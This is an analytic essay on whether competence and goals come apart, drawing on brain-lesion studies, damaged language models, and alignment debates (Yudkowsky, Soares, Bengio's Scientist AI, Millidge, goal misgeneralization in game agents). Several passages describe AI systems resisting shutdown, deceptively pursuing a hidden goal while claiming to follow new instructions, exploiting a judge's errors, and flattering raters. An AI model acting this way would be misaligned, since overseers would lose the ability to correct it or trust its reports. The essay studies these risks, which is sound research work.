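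Plaut used a neural network that he and Shallice had trained to read 40 words. It turned letters into a pattern of meaning, and the meaning into sounds. The pattern of meaning was often rough at first, and a set of "clean-up" units pulled it towards the meaning of the nearest word. Concrete words had many more features of meaning than abstract words. When Plaut removed connections leading from the letters, the words the network could no longer read were mainly abstract, but when he removed connections to the clean-up units, they were mainly concrete.

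Both kinds of word used the whole network, but words with many features relied more on the clean-up units, and words with few relied more on the direct route. Bullinaria replies that the two places where Plaut cut the network still had different functions, so the dispute is largely over whether to call them modules, and he suggests giving up the word.

Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same part of the network could have quite different effects, depending on which connections they happened to remove. A patient with an unusual pattern might therefore be an extreme case of an ordinary injury, so Plaut urged caution in relying on rare patients. Some of this variation could come from the network's small size, since its hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each. Bullinaria found that a single unit in a small network can matter so much that it acts as its own module,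 and that convincing double dissociations often disappear when the network is made larger.

His own larger networks behaved more simply. He trained one with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items, which each followed one of two patterns, and 20 irregular items, which followed none. Half of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the rest. The network learned regular and frequent items first and lost them last when he damaged it, whether he removed connections, removed units or shrank all the weights. In general, such networks produced dissociations in one direction only. The exception was the comparison between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones. Frequency favors the first group and regularity favors the second, so dissociations in both directions can appear without any modules.

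This gives a rival account of the errand patients. They kept the vocabulary and general knowledge they had used for decades, but failed at juggling tasks whose rules they had just learned. A single undivided network would probably also lose the newly learned tasks first. The account fits KD less well. Setting up a stereo and looking for a job were not new to him, and his performance recovered an hour after a pill, which would not happen in a system that had lost connections.

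### Making tea without a goal

The longest debate about whether goals are separate parts of the mind is about how people make hot drinks. Some people with brain damage make errors in routine tasks. *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks* (Niki, Kumada and colleagues, 2019) lists these errors, which include leaving out a step, doing steps in the wrong order, and tearing open a teabag to pour the leaves into the pot. One patient with damage to the right frontal lobe was asked to wrap a gift at a table that also had calligraphy tools on it. The patient first wrote out a list of gifts in calligraphy and then wrapped the gift.

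In 2000 Richard Cooper and Shallice explained such errors with a computer model based on Shallice's idea of competing routines. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes it as a hierarchical network of goals and action routines. Making tea activates the goal of adding sugar, which activates picking up the spoon. Damage weakens the influence of the higher levels, so a routine may run at the wrong time or not at all. In this model, goals are components that damage can weaken without affecting the routines themselves.

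*Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004) describes a network for making tea and coffee that had no units standing for "make tea" or "add sugar". The network received a description of what it was looking at and holding, and produced the next action. Its internal layer also received its own previous state, which let it keep track of where it was in the task. The researchers trained it on correct sequences of actions, adjusting the connections whenever it chose the wrong next step.

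Adding a little random noise to the network's internal layer made it produce the slips of an absent-minded person, such as putting sugar in the tea and then adding cream as if it were coffee. With more noise, its behaviour became fragmented and it left out more steps, much as patients do. If people work the same way, a patient can lose track of a goal without damage to any part of the brain dedicated to holding it.

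Botvinick and Plaut's account made the surprising prediction that an interruption does more harm in the middle of a subtask than at the end, just before a person has to decide what comes next. While adding sugar, their network does the same things whether it is making tea or coffee, so its record of which drink it is making is faint and easily corrupted. Botvinick and Bylsma repeatedly interrupted people who were making coffee and found the predicted effect. This is good evidence for a record of context that strengthens and fades, though a hierarchical model might be adapted to include one.

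Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied that goals cause behaviour and are not just an observer's description of it. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, accused them of mistaking superficial details of the program for matters of principle. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* makes a more awkward criticism of Botvinick and Plaut's network, which is that its training is implausible and it fails to explain why human behaviour is directed at goals. A person who learns that her guest is diabetic can leave the sugar out of the tea without practice, whereas the network would need new training. In two experiments reported in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people adapted their routines to changed circumstances quite readily.

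Both sides could be partly right. The network's internal state differs between tea and coffee, and that difference steers what it does, so something in it functions as a goal for these two drinks. But this goal is tied to the practised sequences. Patients' slips in making tea fit a goal of this kind as well as one stored in a separate component. The errands tests, however, ask people to follow a combination of rules they have never practised, and the network has no way of doing that.

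### Damaging language models

Researchers have now run the same kind of experiment on much larger networks that were not built to model the brain. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA, a language model that can also process images. They multiplied some of its weights by random noise, one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million responses as it named 175 pictures from a clinical test. They compared its errors with those of 88 people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke.

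The study's best feature is that its predictions came from the model's design. LLaVA chooses between words of related meaning but has no stage that assembles speech sounds. Damage should therefore reproduce patients' errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", on the same pictures, but not their errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat". For six of the eight kinds of response, the model's rates across pictures correlated with the patients' at between 0.32 and 0.50. For the other two, sound-based word errors and nonsense words unrelated to the target, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, and neither was significant.

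Two of the six matches were weaker tests, because Yang and colleagues had made no detailed predictions for those categories. Some of the agreement may also come from certain pictures being hard for everyone, perhaps because their names are rare. Bullinaria's networks also lost rare items first.

Another group that includes several of the same researchers went further and estimated which human brain injury corresponds to a damaged model's errors. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical formula on stroke patients to estimate the location of brain damage from a patient's mix of errors. They applied it to the errors of damaged versions of LLaVA, then compared each estimated injury with the real injuries of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was better than chance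 in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68% of the sentence-completion conditions.

This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the formula is based only on data from people and will assign a plausible human injury to anything that produces a human-looking mix of errors. For instance, it linked LLaVA's errors of sound to the brain's pathway for speech sounds, which LLaVA does not have. Fridriksson and colleagues themselves say that the match does not imply a shared mechanism.

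*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether abilities occupy separate parts of a model. The researchers switched off attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words in a text, and asked the model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained mostly on patients' speech judged whether the answers resembled aphasia in general, the halting speech of Broca's aphasia, or the fluent but empty speech of Wernicke's. In 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target impairment, they found a set of heads whose loss produced the target impairment. Experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers.

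The sets of heads for different kinds of aphasia overlapped considerably, so the models did not have one part for grammar and another for meaning. A stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplied, whereas these researchers tried head after head until the classifier detected the intended kind of aphasia. Their result shows that such lesions exist in the models, but it provides little evidence about what a typical lesion would do. The same paper reports that Roll and colleagues gave damaged models an aphasia test and concluded that the errors did not really resemble aphasia.

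All three studies test language. A comparison with Shallice and Burgess's patients would require giving a damaged model an errand and checking whether it still understands the instruction it fails to carry out, and none of the studies does this.

### Reading a machine's faults off a patient

Some researchers argue for a dissociation without damaging the model, by comparing what it does well and badly, as they might with a patient. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguished knowing the rules and patterns of a language from using language to reason and act in the world. People with severe aphasia can often still do arithmetic and solve logical problems, which suggests that the brain handles the two separately. Mahowald and colleagues argued that models of the time had nearly mastered the rules and patterns but were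 inconsistent at using language, and might need separate mechanisms for that.

The patients are good evidence about people, but for models they are only a guide to what to test. A model could still learn to reason with the same mechanisms it uses for language. Mahowald and colleagues allowed for a similar possibility, that specialized parts might emerge in training without anyone designing them.

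Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Beyond Scaling* that patients with prefrontal damage keep their language and knowledge but "categorically fail" at multi-step planning, and that today's leading language models "occupy precisely this pathological state". They conclude that AI agents need a separate executive system, and that it should run on the user's device.

The clinical premise is too strong, because frontal patients in the Hotel task did divide their time, though worse on average than healthy people, who were themselves far from perfect. The inference is a bigger problem, because damage to a separate executive system is only one way to end up knowledgeable but bad at planning, and Plaut's and Bullinaria's networks suggest others. If the cause were a missing component, further training of the same undivided network should not improve planning much, yet the *International AI Safety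 Report 2026* attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to such training. The argument for running the system on the user's device has to rest on Tian and colleagues' points about delay and access to local data, because evidence from brain injuries has no bearing on where a system should run.

In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, the mathematician David Mumford (2026) uses the frontal lobe to describe a different fault. He describes language models as "missing the frontal brain lobe" because they only respond to requests and do not act on their own. This is more like the professor who sat silent until someone asked him a question than the man who gets stuck in a shop. Mumford also describes an AI model that ran an office vending machine, ordered a stock of tungsten cubes after one employee asked for one, and emptied its account. That model had no difficulty starting to act. "No frontal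 lobe" can therefore mean failing to plan, failing to start or starting something foolish, which makes it too vague to be a useful diagnosis.

### What damage leaves open about learning

In a lesion study, researchers remove part of a finished system and record which abilities are lost together. If the statistics are good and each of two lesion groups outscores the other on a different task, the study can show that one ability depends on something that another can do without. Soares's claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, however, is about undamaged systems in new situations.

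Damage provides a little evidence about learning. In Bullinaria's networks, the items learned first were the last to be lost, so the order of loss is a clue to the order of learning. But this evidence concerns only items the network had practised and how well it had mastered them.

Reading disorders provide more direct evidence about generalization. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and every made-up word he was given, but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Reading a made-up word means applying a skill to something new, so an injury can evidently leave a reader with what he has stored but without the ability to extend it. These cases don't show how far an uninjured reader's skill extends, or whether his goals would extend as far.

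Skills and goals can generalize differently without depending on separate parts. Langosco's coin-game program learned both in one undamaged network, and only the skills still worked as intended when the coin was moved. Cutting connections in that network might show whether the two depend on different units, but it would not explain why the network learned the wrong goal, because that depended on where the coin was during training.

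Even if a system has separate parts, one won't necessarily fail in a new environment while the other keeps working. An engineer could produce a clean double dissociation in PlaNet by damaging either of its two learned models and sparing the other, yet the intact models might both work well in a new environment or both fail. The children with early frontal damage are also a poor test of this, because their surroundings did not change the way the coin's position did.

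## Two claims about AI that depend on separating competence from goals

Arguments about the risks of AI separate competence from goals in two ways. One view is that a machine could be highly intelligent and have no goals, which would make it fairly safe. The other is that a machine's skills will carry over to new situations but the goals its developers intended will not, which would make it dangerous. The first view could be true of some machines and the second of others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

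### An AI that waits for someone to ask

Rafal Smigrodzki argued on extropy-chat, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, that an AI built only to understand the world, "like a cortex without much else", was unlikely to turn against its owners. He reasoned that people have complex brain circuits for producing motivation, so the ability to think presumably doesn't produce it by itself. Soon afterwards, in March 2005, he wrote to the list about athymhormia, another name for auto-activation deficit. He took it as support for his argument because the patients stop wanting even to eat but think more or less normally when someone prompts them. He predicted that the first useful general AI would be at least mildly athymhormic. He asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hoped to build a "Friendly" AI with benevolent goals, for his opinion.

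Yudkowsky (2005), in *The athymhormic AI*, replied that thinking requires goals. "You have to decide what to think," he wrote, as well as where to use computing power and which information is worth having. He did not know how to build an efficient estimator of real-world probabilities without a system for weighing expected benefits.

Suppose a farmer can harvest his wheat today and sell it for £800. Waiting a day would bring him £1,000 if the weather stays dry and £400 if it rains, and the two are equally likely. Waiting is worth £700 on average, so without a forecast he should harvest today. With a perfect forecast he would wait only when it was going to be dry, and would average £900, so the forecast is worth £100 to him. A forecast for an empty stretch of ocean might remove just as much uncertainty and be worth nothing. A machine with limited computing time has no reason to work on the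 farmer's forecast first unless something ranks it above the other.

But the ranking can come from outside the machine, since the farmer can ask for the forecast he needs. Yudkowsky's argument shows that useful thinking needs priorities, but not that the thinker has to supply them or care what happens to the wheat.

Yudkowsky's explanation for the patients was that natural selection built the human mind out of many makeshift mechanisms, so an injury can disable the goal system for eating and spare the one for thinking. He thought a well-designed AI would use the same mechanism for both. He speculated that with athymhormia he might keep the reasoning habits he had already made automatic and lose only the desire to improve them, so he would seem about as intelligent as he had been the year before. He also questioned whether generalizing to AIs from brain-damaged humans is any wiser than generalizing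 from normal ones.

The patient cases don't clearly support Smigrodzki's view anyway. The silent professor said he thought of nothing between his neurologist's questions, which is roughly what we would expect if thinking needs a goal and another person's question can serve as one.

Yudkowsky predicted that an athymhormic AI would either fall behind its rivals or, if it prospered, lose its athymhormia. Events have since given both men some support. The first AI systems that many people found useful for almost any subject were language models, which compute nothing until they receive text. Developers then began adding the missing initiative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading companies now concentrate on agents that plan and act by themselves. However, Yudkowsky expected the change because a system without goals would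 think less well, whereas companies have an obvious commercial reason to want software that finishes a job unattended.

### Long tasks and obstacles

Defenders of Yudkowsky's position have since based the argument on long tasks rather than on thinking. Suppose an AI system has to get a hospital built, but a supplier goes bankrupt, the ground turns out to be waterlogged and the council refuses a permit. No plan made in advance can cover every such surprise, so the system has to keep returning to the same target after each one. They argue that "wanting" need only mean this persistence, and that the system need not feel anything.

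This kind of persistence would be dangerous if the target were wrong, because an attempt to switch the system off would be another obstacle to get around. The argument implies only that a system that succeeds at long tasks will have some target, not necessarily the one the developers trained for.

If wanting is defined this way, its link to long tasks is almost true by definition. Critics reply that this kind of wanting is too weak to support the alarming conclusion. A model might be equally good at answering "What should we do next to get the hospital built?" and the same question about a theatre. If someone asks it again after every setback, the hospital gets built, even though the model has no attachment to hospitals. Similarly, a chess program reaches checkmate against almost any defence but does nothing to stop a person from unplugging the computer.

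The defenders can answer that the whole system matters, because a model and the scaffolding that keeps prompting it could together pursue a goal relentlessly even if the model alone would not. That is right, but it matters a great deal where the goal is. An operator can read and replace a goal in the written instructions, but if training for long tasks has built one into the weights, new instructions may not remove it, and it may be there without anyone knowing.

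### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues are betting that people can have most of the benefits of advanced AI without goals of either kind. They propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty, so the system answers a question with a probability. Developers would train it to explain what it observes, including human behaviour, rather than to imitate or please people.

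They think it could help human scientists, help researchers build more intelligent systems safely, and act as a check on AI agents. As a check, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will do serious harm. For example, if the estimate were 3% and the operators accepted no more than 1%, the software would block the action.

A system that only answers questions can still influence the world through its answers. A published election forecast may change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest two main precautions. The training objective would not depend on what happens in the world after the system answers, and it would have a single best solution, so that more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution rather than to some hidden aim. The system could also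 make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

Yudkowsky argues that a thinker needs to know which information is worth having, but Bengio and colleagues say that probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments. A system could recommend the experiment about which its leading theories disagree most, without any view on how the world ought to be. This method would give the empty ocean the same priority as the farm, so people would still have to choose the subject. The Scientist AI would be athymhormic by design, and its users would prompt it as the neurologist prompts a patient.

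The paper is a research plan that argues for its approach without demonstrating that it works. Its weakest point is that a system that waits for people to choose its questions may be too slow to compete with agents that choose their own. Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this, since one purpose of their system is to guard against agents that others build despite the risks.

Two kinds of observation would count against the claim that competence can come without goals. First, a system trained only to predict might change its forecasts when it expected people to read them, in ways that pushed events towards a particular outcome. Second, systems like the Scientist AI might persistently do much worse than agents with the same data and computing power, even on questions that people had chosen for them. This gap would mean Yudkowsky was right about the cognitive disadvantage.

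The argument about long tasks needs a different test. Someone could ask an agent to build the hospital and, halfway through, tell it to build a theatre instead. If it reliably switched at once, its persistence came from its instructions. If it kept directing money and materials to the hospital while claiming to work on the theatre, it would have a goal that the instructions did not control.

### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

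The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is often mistaken for an answer to these questions. He argued in 2012 that an agent of any level of intelligence could in principle pursue any goal, however trivial. The name comes from the mathematical term for dimensions that vary independently. His best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

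The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It is a good reply to the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would necessarily see what is right and do it. But it doesn't show that a machine could be intelligent and have no goal at all, and it doesn't predict which goals training will produce. Training for competence may keep producing the same goals, just as a breeder who selects dogs for size may keep getting the same temperament, even though a dog of any size could in principle have any temperament.

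*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) objects that intelligence and values are not independent in any real system. In animals they evolved together. A bitter taste is unpleasant, and it also predicts that the food may be poisonous. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the rest. Values therefore filter what is relevant to an animal from what is not.

Heylighen argues that thinking would be impossible without such filters. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns could go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be written in 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways. No computer could search that many possibilities for the one that best serves a goal. This is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem.

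Heylighen argues that language models avoid the problem by restricting themselves to plausible continuations of a text. They learn what is plausible from human writing, which is full of human values. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest using people as raw material, because little in its training makes that a likely next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

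The frame problem shows that an intelligent system must ignore nearly all of its options, but not that it needs human values to do so. Chess programs narrow their search very effectively with rules about which positions look promising, and those rules contain no ethics. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would need a good sense of what is relevant to making paperclips.

Heylighen also argues that no agent could remove every obstacle to its goal, because the obstacles range from termites to sunspots and removing one can create another, as when replacing wood with metal to keep out termites brings rust. But an agent can pursue its goal without a complete list of obstacles, as people who build hospitals do when they deal with problems as they meet them.

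His own discussion of safety weakens his conclusion further. He says that developers have to teach models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and that users may get around this training. He also imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the boss, and says that developers can prevent such obvious wrongs with safeguards. If the same model can help with a bomb or refuse to, depending on its later training, then its abilities and values can vary at least somewhat independently.

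It is still reasonable to claim that a system that learns from human writing will probably start out closer to human values than a system with a goal picked at random from all possible goals. That counts against treating orthogonality as a forecast, but not against the thesis itself, which isn't one.

### Why skills might spread further than goals

Soares expects that some AI system will eventually become good enough at fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the whole world, without specific training for its most impressive feats. He thinks its alignment will fail to carry over at the same moment, and he calls this the "sharp left turn".

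His argument overlaps with Yudkowsky's, and both start from feedback. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Gradient descent then corrects whatever produced those predictions. Goals do not get this feedback. Trainers can penalize bad behaviour in the cases they test, but training does not correct a goal that matches the intended one in all those cases and differs only elsewhere.

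A robot might learn to deliver parcels in an office where, during training, the parcels are always red and the reception desk is always beside the front door. It could learn to take parcels to reception, red things to reception, parcels to the front door, or red things to the front door, and all four goals would earn the same reward. Ten such two-way ambiguities would leave 1,024 goals that fit the training equally well. The trainers could rule out half of them by moving the desk upstairs, but they would have to notice the ambiguity first. By contrast, a mistaken belief about how much parcels weigh would make the robot drop them whichever goal it had, so training tends to remove such a belief even if nobody has thought of it.

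Beliefs can be ambiguous too. If every red parcel in training was heavy, the robot may have learned that red things are heavy, and nothing will have corrected it. But when it crushes a light one, the mistake interferes with whatever it is trying to do, so a capable system has a reason to find out what went wrong. A robot that wants to take red things to the front door, and does so, has not failed at what it was trying to do. Its developers can tell it they meant something else, but this gives it a reason to change only if it already cares what they meant.

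This difference is the most persuasive part of the case because it would matter even if AI improved slowly. But it depends on the system being able to observe the consequences of the error. A system would discover a false belief about how to grip a parcel within seconds, while it might hold one about the long-term effects of an economic policy for decades.

The next premise is that competence has a common core. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as adding up different objects teaches the same arithmetic. Soares compares this core to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. Competence does not determine what a system uses it for, and he sees nothing that pulls systems towards the values people want ("There's no analogous alignment well to slide into").

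He also thinks that sliding into the well will damage whatever alignment a system had. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that uses many video games and simulations to train its AI not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let certain characters remove it from a game. Both lessons seem to work. When the AI becomes much more capable, the first lesson lasts because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but the second fails because the AI can't achieve much once it is switched off. *AGI Ruin* compares this kind of training to teaching a system that understands arithmetic to make an exception and answer that 222 + 222 = 555. Repeated training might produce that answer on familiar problems, but the answer conflicts with everything else the system knows.

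This step assumes that the AI is pursuing something in the world. A system of the kind Bengio and colleagues want would have no outcome to protect by staying switched on. If competence can come without goals, Soares's argument applies only to AIs that pursue goals, which are the kind companies are most eager to build.

Yudkowsky also points out that the people who rate a system's answers make systematic errors, so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings will learn the errors too. If raters slightly prefer flattery, a flattering model will score better than an honest one, and training will favour the wrong goal before the model has met any unfamiliar situation.

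### Evolution as a precedent

Soares and Yudkowsky have one historical example, human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more copies of their genes. It produced creatures that liked food and sex, which served that end well enough at the time. Those creatures then became intelligent enough to understand genetics and land on the Moon, but they also invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares observes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly anyone is eager to replace the enjoyment of a good meal with calculations about reproduction.

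Yudkowsky roughly estimates that farming came 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human ability. He says the link with reproduction survived even farming and broke only with a burst of technology near the end. He infers that an AI's alignment could look sound for most of its development.

Critics object that evolution doesn't train minds the way gradient descent trains networks. It shapes genes, which set up how a brain learns and some basic rewards, such as the taste of sugar. Each brain then learns from the beginning, so a child who grows up in a city has a new brain that learns from city life, not one that was trained on the savanna and then moved. The critics attribute the sudden rise in human ability to people beginning to pass on what they had learned, which had previously been lost when they died. AI developers already train their systems on accumulated human knowledge, so there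 may be no comparable leap still to come.

Yudkowsky expected objections like this and thought they were weak. He says that however different the two processes are, this is the only case in which an outer selection process has produced general intelligence, and that intelligence did not share the aim it was selected for.

The critics have the stronger case, because a single example is weak evidence when its mechanism differs in ways that matter. The example still illustrates a different danger. If the taste for sugar is like a reward that developers choose, then people who grow up with ice cream and eat too much of it have learned exactly what the reward reinforced, but the reward was a poor stand-in for health in a world with ice cream. Developers, unlike evolution, can foresee such a problem and change the reward, as Soares acknowledges. The argument from feedback doesn't depend on the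 analogy with evolution.

The same critics expect alignment methods to cope with rapid progress. Human feedback still works, perhaps with some adjustment, when developers change a model's design or train it more efficiently. They worry more about systems that produce their own training data, because data affect a model's values more than its design does, and small departures from the intended values could build up over many rounds.

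### Judging an outcome and bringing it about

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He started from a passing remark in a paper on training language models with human feedback. Such training often uses a second model, the reward model, to score the first one's answers, and the paper conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model it scores. Millidge thinks this is true in general, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about.

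He gives five reasons. Reward models are often tiny, sometimes a single layer on top of a large language model, yet work well. An unsure judge can assume the worst, whereas someone pursuing a goal has to take risks. In mathematics, checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. People rarely get into trouble by mistaking bad situations for good ones. More often, they don't know what they want or can't get it. And small children know when things are not going their way long before they can do much about it.

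It is plausible that a language model needs little extra training to recognize what people value, because it has already read an enormous amount about it. But a small reward model works well because of the large model it is built on, so it is a poor example of alignment advancing faster than capability. The comparison with proofs has a similar weakness. A proof contains everything needed to check it, but judging a plan for a new drug or law requires predicting what the plan will do, which is one of the hardest skills there is.

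Playing safe helps only if the system making the judgment can detect its own uncertainty. The network in Langosco's coin game showed no sign of uncertainty as it ran past the coin. The comparison with children is not encouraging either. Children know what they themselves want, but alignment would require them to want what their parents want, and two-year-olds often do not.

The larger difficulty is that Millidge's reasons mostly concern whether a system can tell good outcomes from bad, while Soares doubts that this knowledge will control what the system does. He expects a capable system to learn good answers to moral questions along with everything else, so a model's good answers don't reassure him. Shallice and Burgess's patients show that a person can know exactly what he should have done and still not have done it. They are only an analogy, but anyone who argues from a model's understanding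 of human values to its behaviour has to explain how that understanding leads to the behaviour.

Millidge acknowledges much of this. He says he doesn't fully understand how developers would instil values in the parts of a system that act from trained habit rather than explicit planning. He also warns that a powerful system that optimized directly for a weaker judge's approval might exploit the judge's mistakes.

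Suppose, for example, that one in every thousand plans an agent thinks of is a bad plan that the judge wrongly gives top marks. If the agent submits the first plan it thinks of, it will fool the judge 0.1% of the time. If it thinks of 10,000 independent plans and submits the one with the highest mark, the chance that at least one of them is a bad plan with top marks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The agent might still submit a good plan that also got top marks, but if good plans are rare or hard to find, it will probably submit a bad one. In that case, searching through more plans makes the agent more likely to fool the judge, even though the judge's error rate stays the same.

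### Three meanings of "further"

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "further", which people use in at least three ways.

| What "further" means | What the claim predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Over a wider range of situations | As situations become less like training, the system abandons the intended goal before it loses its skill | Systems that become clumsy in strange situations but still attempt the intended task |
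| With a better chance of being learned at all | Varied training produces general skill and some unintended goal | Training that reliably produces the intended goal, even in tests designed to tell it apart from its rivals |
| Through a jump in capability | A goal that guided the system before the jump no longer guides it afterwards | Large jumps after which earlier safety training still works without repair |

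The coin game fits the second meaning better, although it looks like a case of skill covering a wider range than the goal. As far as anyone can tell, the network never learned the intended goal, and the goal it did learn carried over well. The remedy here is more varied training. To show that goals cover a narrower range than skill, researchers would need a system that passed tests separating the coin from the end of the level, then stopped pursuing the coin in a less familiar setting.

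Even then, a sceptic could say the system had learned a slightly different goal all along. There may be no sharp line between a goal that fails to generalize and one that someone misidentified. The practical question is whether developers can find the failures and train them away faster than new situations produce them.

Both sides can be right under different conditions. Values can extend beyond abilities, since people who have no idea how to make a deadly virus are still firmly against making one. Developers can therefore teach an AI to reject things that nobody yet knows how to do, and Millidge is right to find this encouraging. But they can only do this for things they can describe. The rule against opening other people's letters was clear until email arrived, and became even less clear once companies could infer a message's contents from who sent it and when. An AI that kept building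 on its own discoveries would constantly face cases like these, and its developers would not have considered most of them.

If people stay involved at every step, they can say what they want as each new option appears. The pessimists' case is much stronger for a system that makes long chains of discoveries alone, because nobody would be there to answer the questions its training left open.

The claim about jumps is the hardest to test in advance, as Soares admits. He says people have already seen most of the early evidence he expects, so anyone who is sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could an AI that passes certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. But he doesn't specify the thresholds and says only that he hopes to know them when he sees them. Until someone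 specifies them, optimists can count every smooth improvement in AI as evidence against him, and he can reply each time that the improvement was too small to matter.

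## Wrong goals with intact skill in navigation, game and robot agents

Since 2021, researchers have used agents that play simple games to test whether ordinary training produces skill along with the wrong goal. Nobody can yet test what a large jump in capability would do to an AI system's goals.

### Coins, cheese and chests

Langosco and colleagues trained their coin-game network on about 100,000 randomly generated levels, too many to memorize, so it had to learn how to get past enemies and obstacles in general. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the network usually ran past it. Coins still had some effect on the network's behavior, since it missed them less often than it would have if they had been invisible.

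Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels largely fixed this, and more variation helped further.

The same group trained another network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese in the top right corner, but it learned to go to the corner instead. This habit was harder to remove than the coin network's habit of running right. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped gradually, but the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A plausible reason is that a network that always runs right misses the whole reward when the coin is in the middle of a level, whereas a mouse that heads for the corner needs only a few extra steps to reach cheese a few squares away.

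*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions can fail to correct a goal. Suppose the coin is at the right end of all but one in 1,000 training levels. A network that always runs right still collects 99.9% of the available reward, so training that maximizes average reward puts little pressure on it to change. Regret is the gap between what a network earns and the most it could have earned. Training that minimizes the largest expected regret would concentrate on the exceptional level, where the network earns 0 out of 10. The paper proves that the wrong goal can survive training that approximately maximizes average reward, but not training that minimizes the largest regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted wrong goals better than standard training on random levels, though they didn't always find the ideal solution. They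 also work only if training can produce the exceptional levels.

In a third game from Langosco's group, the network earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening one used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory displayed in the corner of the screen.

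### A definition that requires ability

Langosco's formal test treats purposeful behavior that earns little reward as a sign of a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Without that condition, a delivery robot that leaves parcels on porches because it can't open doors might count as having the goal of leaving them there.

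Networks of this kind learn to collect coins when they train with scattered ones. But meeting Shah's definition depends on whether the particular network that ran past the coin could collect it after a little tuning.

One of Shah's examples meets the condition more clearly. An agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. In training, each game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. When games lasted 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. It could evidently collect apples, because it collected some. Like the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for spoiled food, it kept working for something that was no longer useful. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem.

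Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to produce wrong goals, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such goals arise in practice. The definition also covers very simple goals. For example, they showed a language model ten algebra problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

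### Wrong goal, failed skill or shortcut?

A sceptic could say that the coin network has no goal either. It may have failed to recognize a coin in an unusual place, which would be a failure of skill, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as moving right and jumping whenever something is in the way.

Langosco and colleagues tested their formal measure of goal-directedness on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered until it reached a memorized route. But they had scripted these paths, and the only alternative to an agent was a very simple machine that reacts only to the square in front of it, so a slightly more sophisticated shortcut might be mistaken for goal-directed behavior. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in more complex games.

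Running to the end of the level could mean "go right" or "go to the wall", so they changed the coin game again to make the wall passable. The network went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference to them. So the two parts, built on shared layers, had learned different wrong goals, one to go right and the other to reach the wall. That makes it harder to think of the network as a set of skills serving a single goal. "Go right" is also so simple that it is hard to distinguish from a habit.

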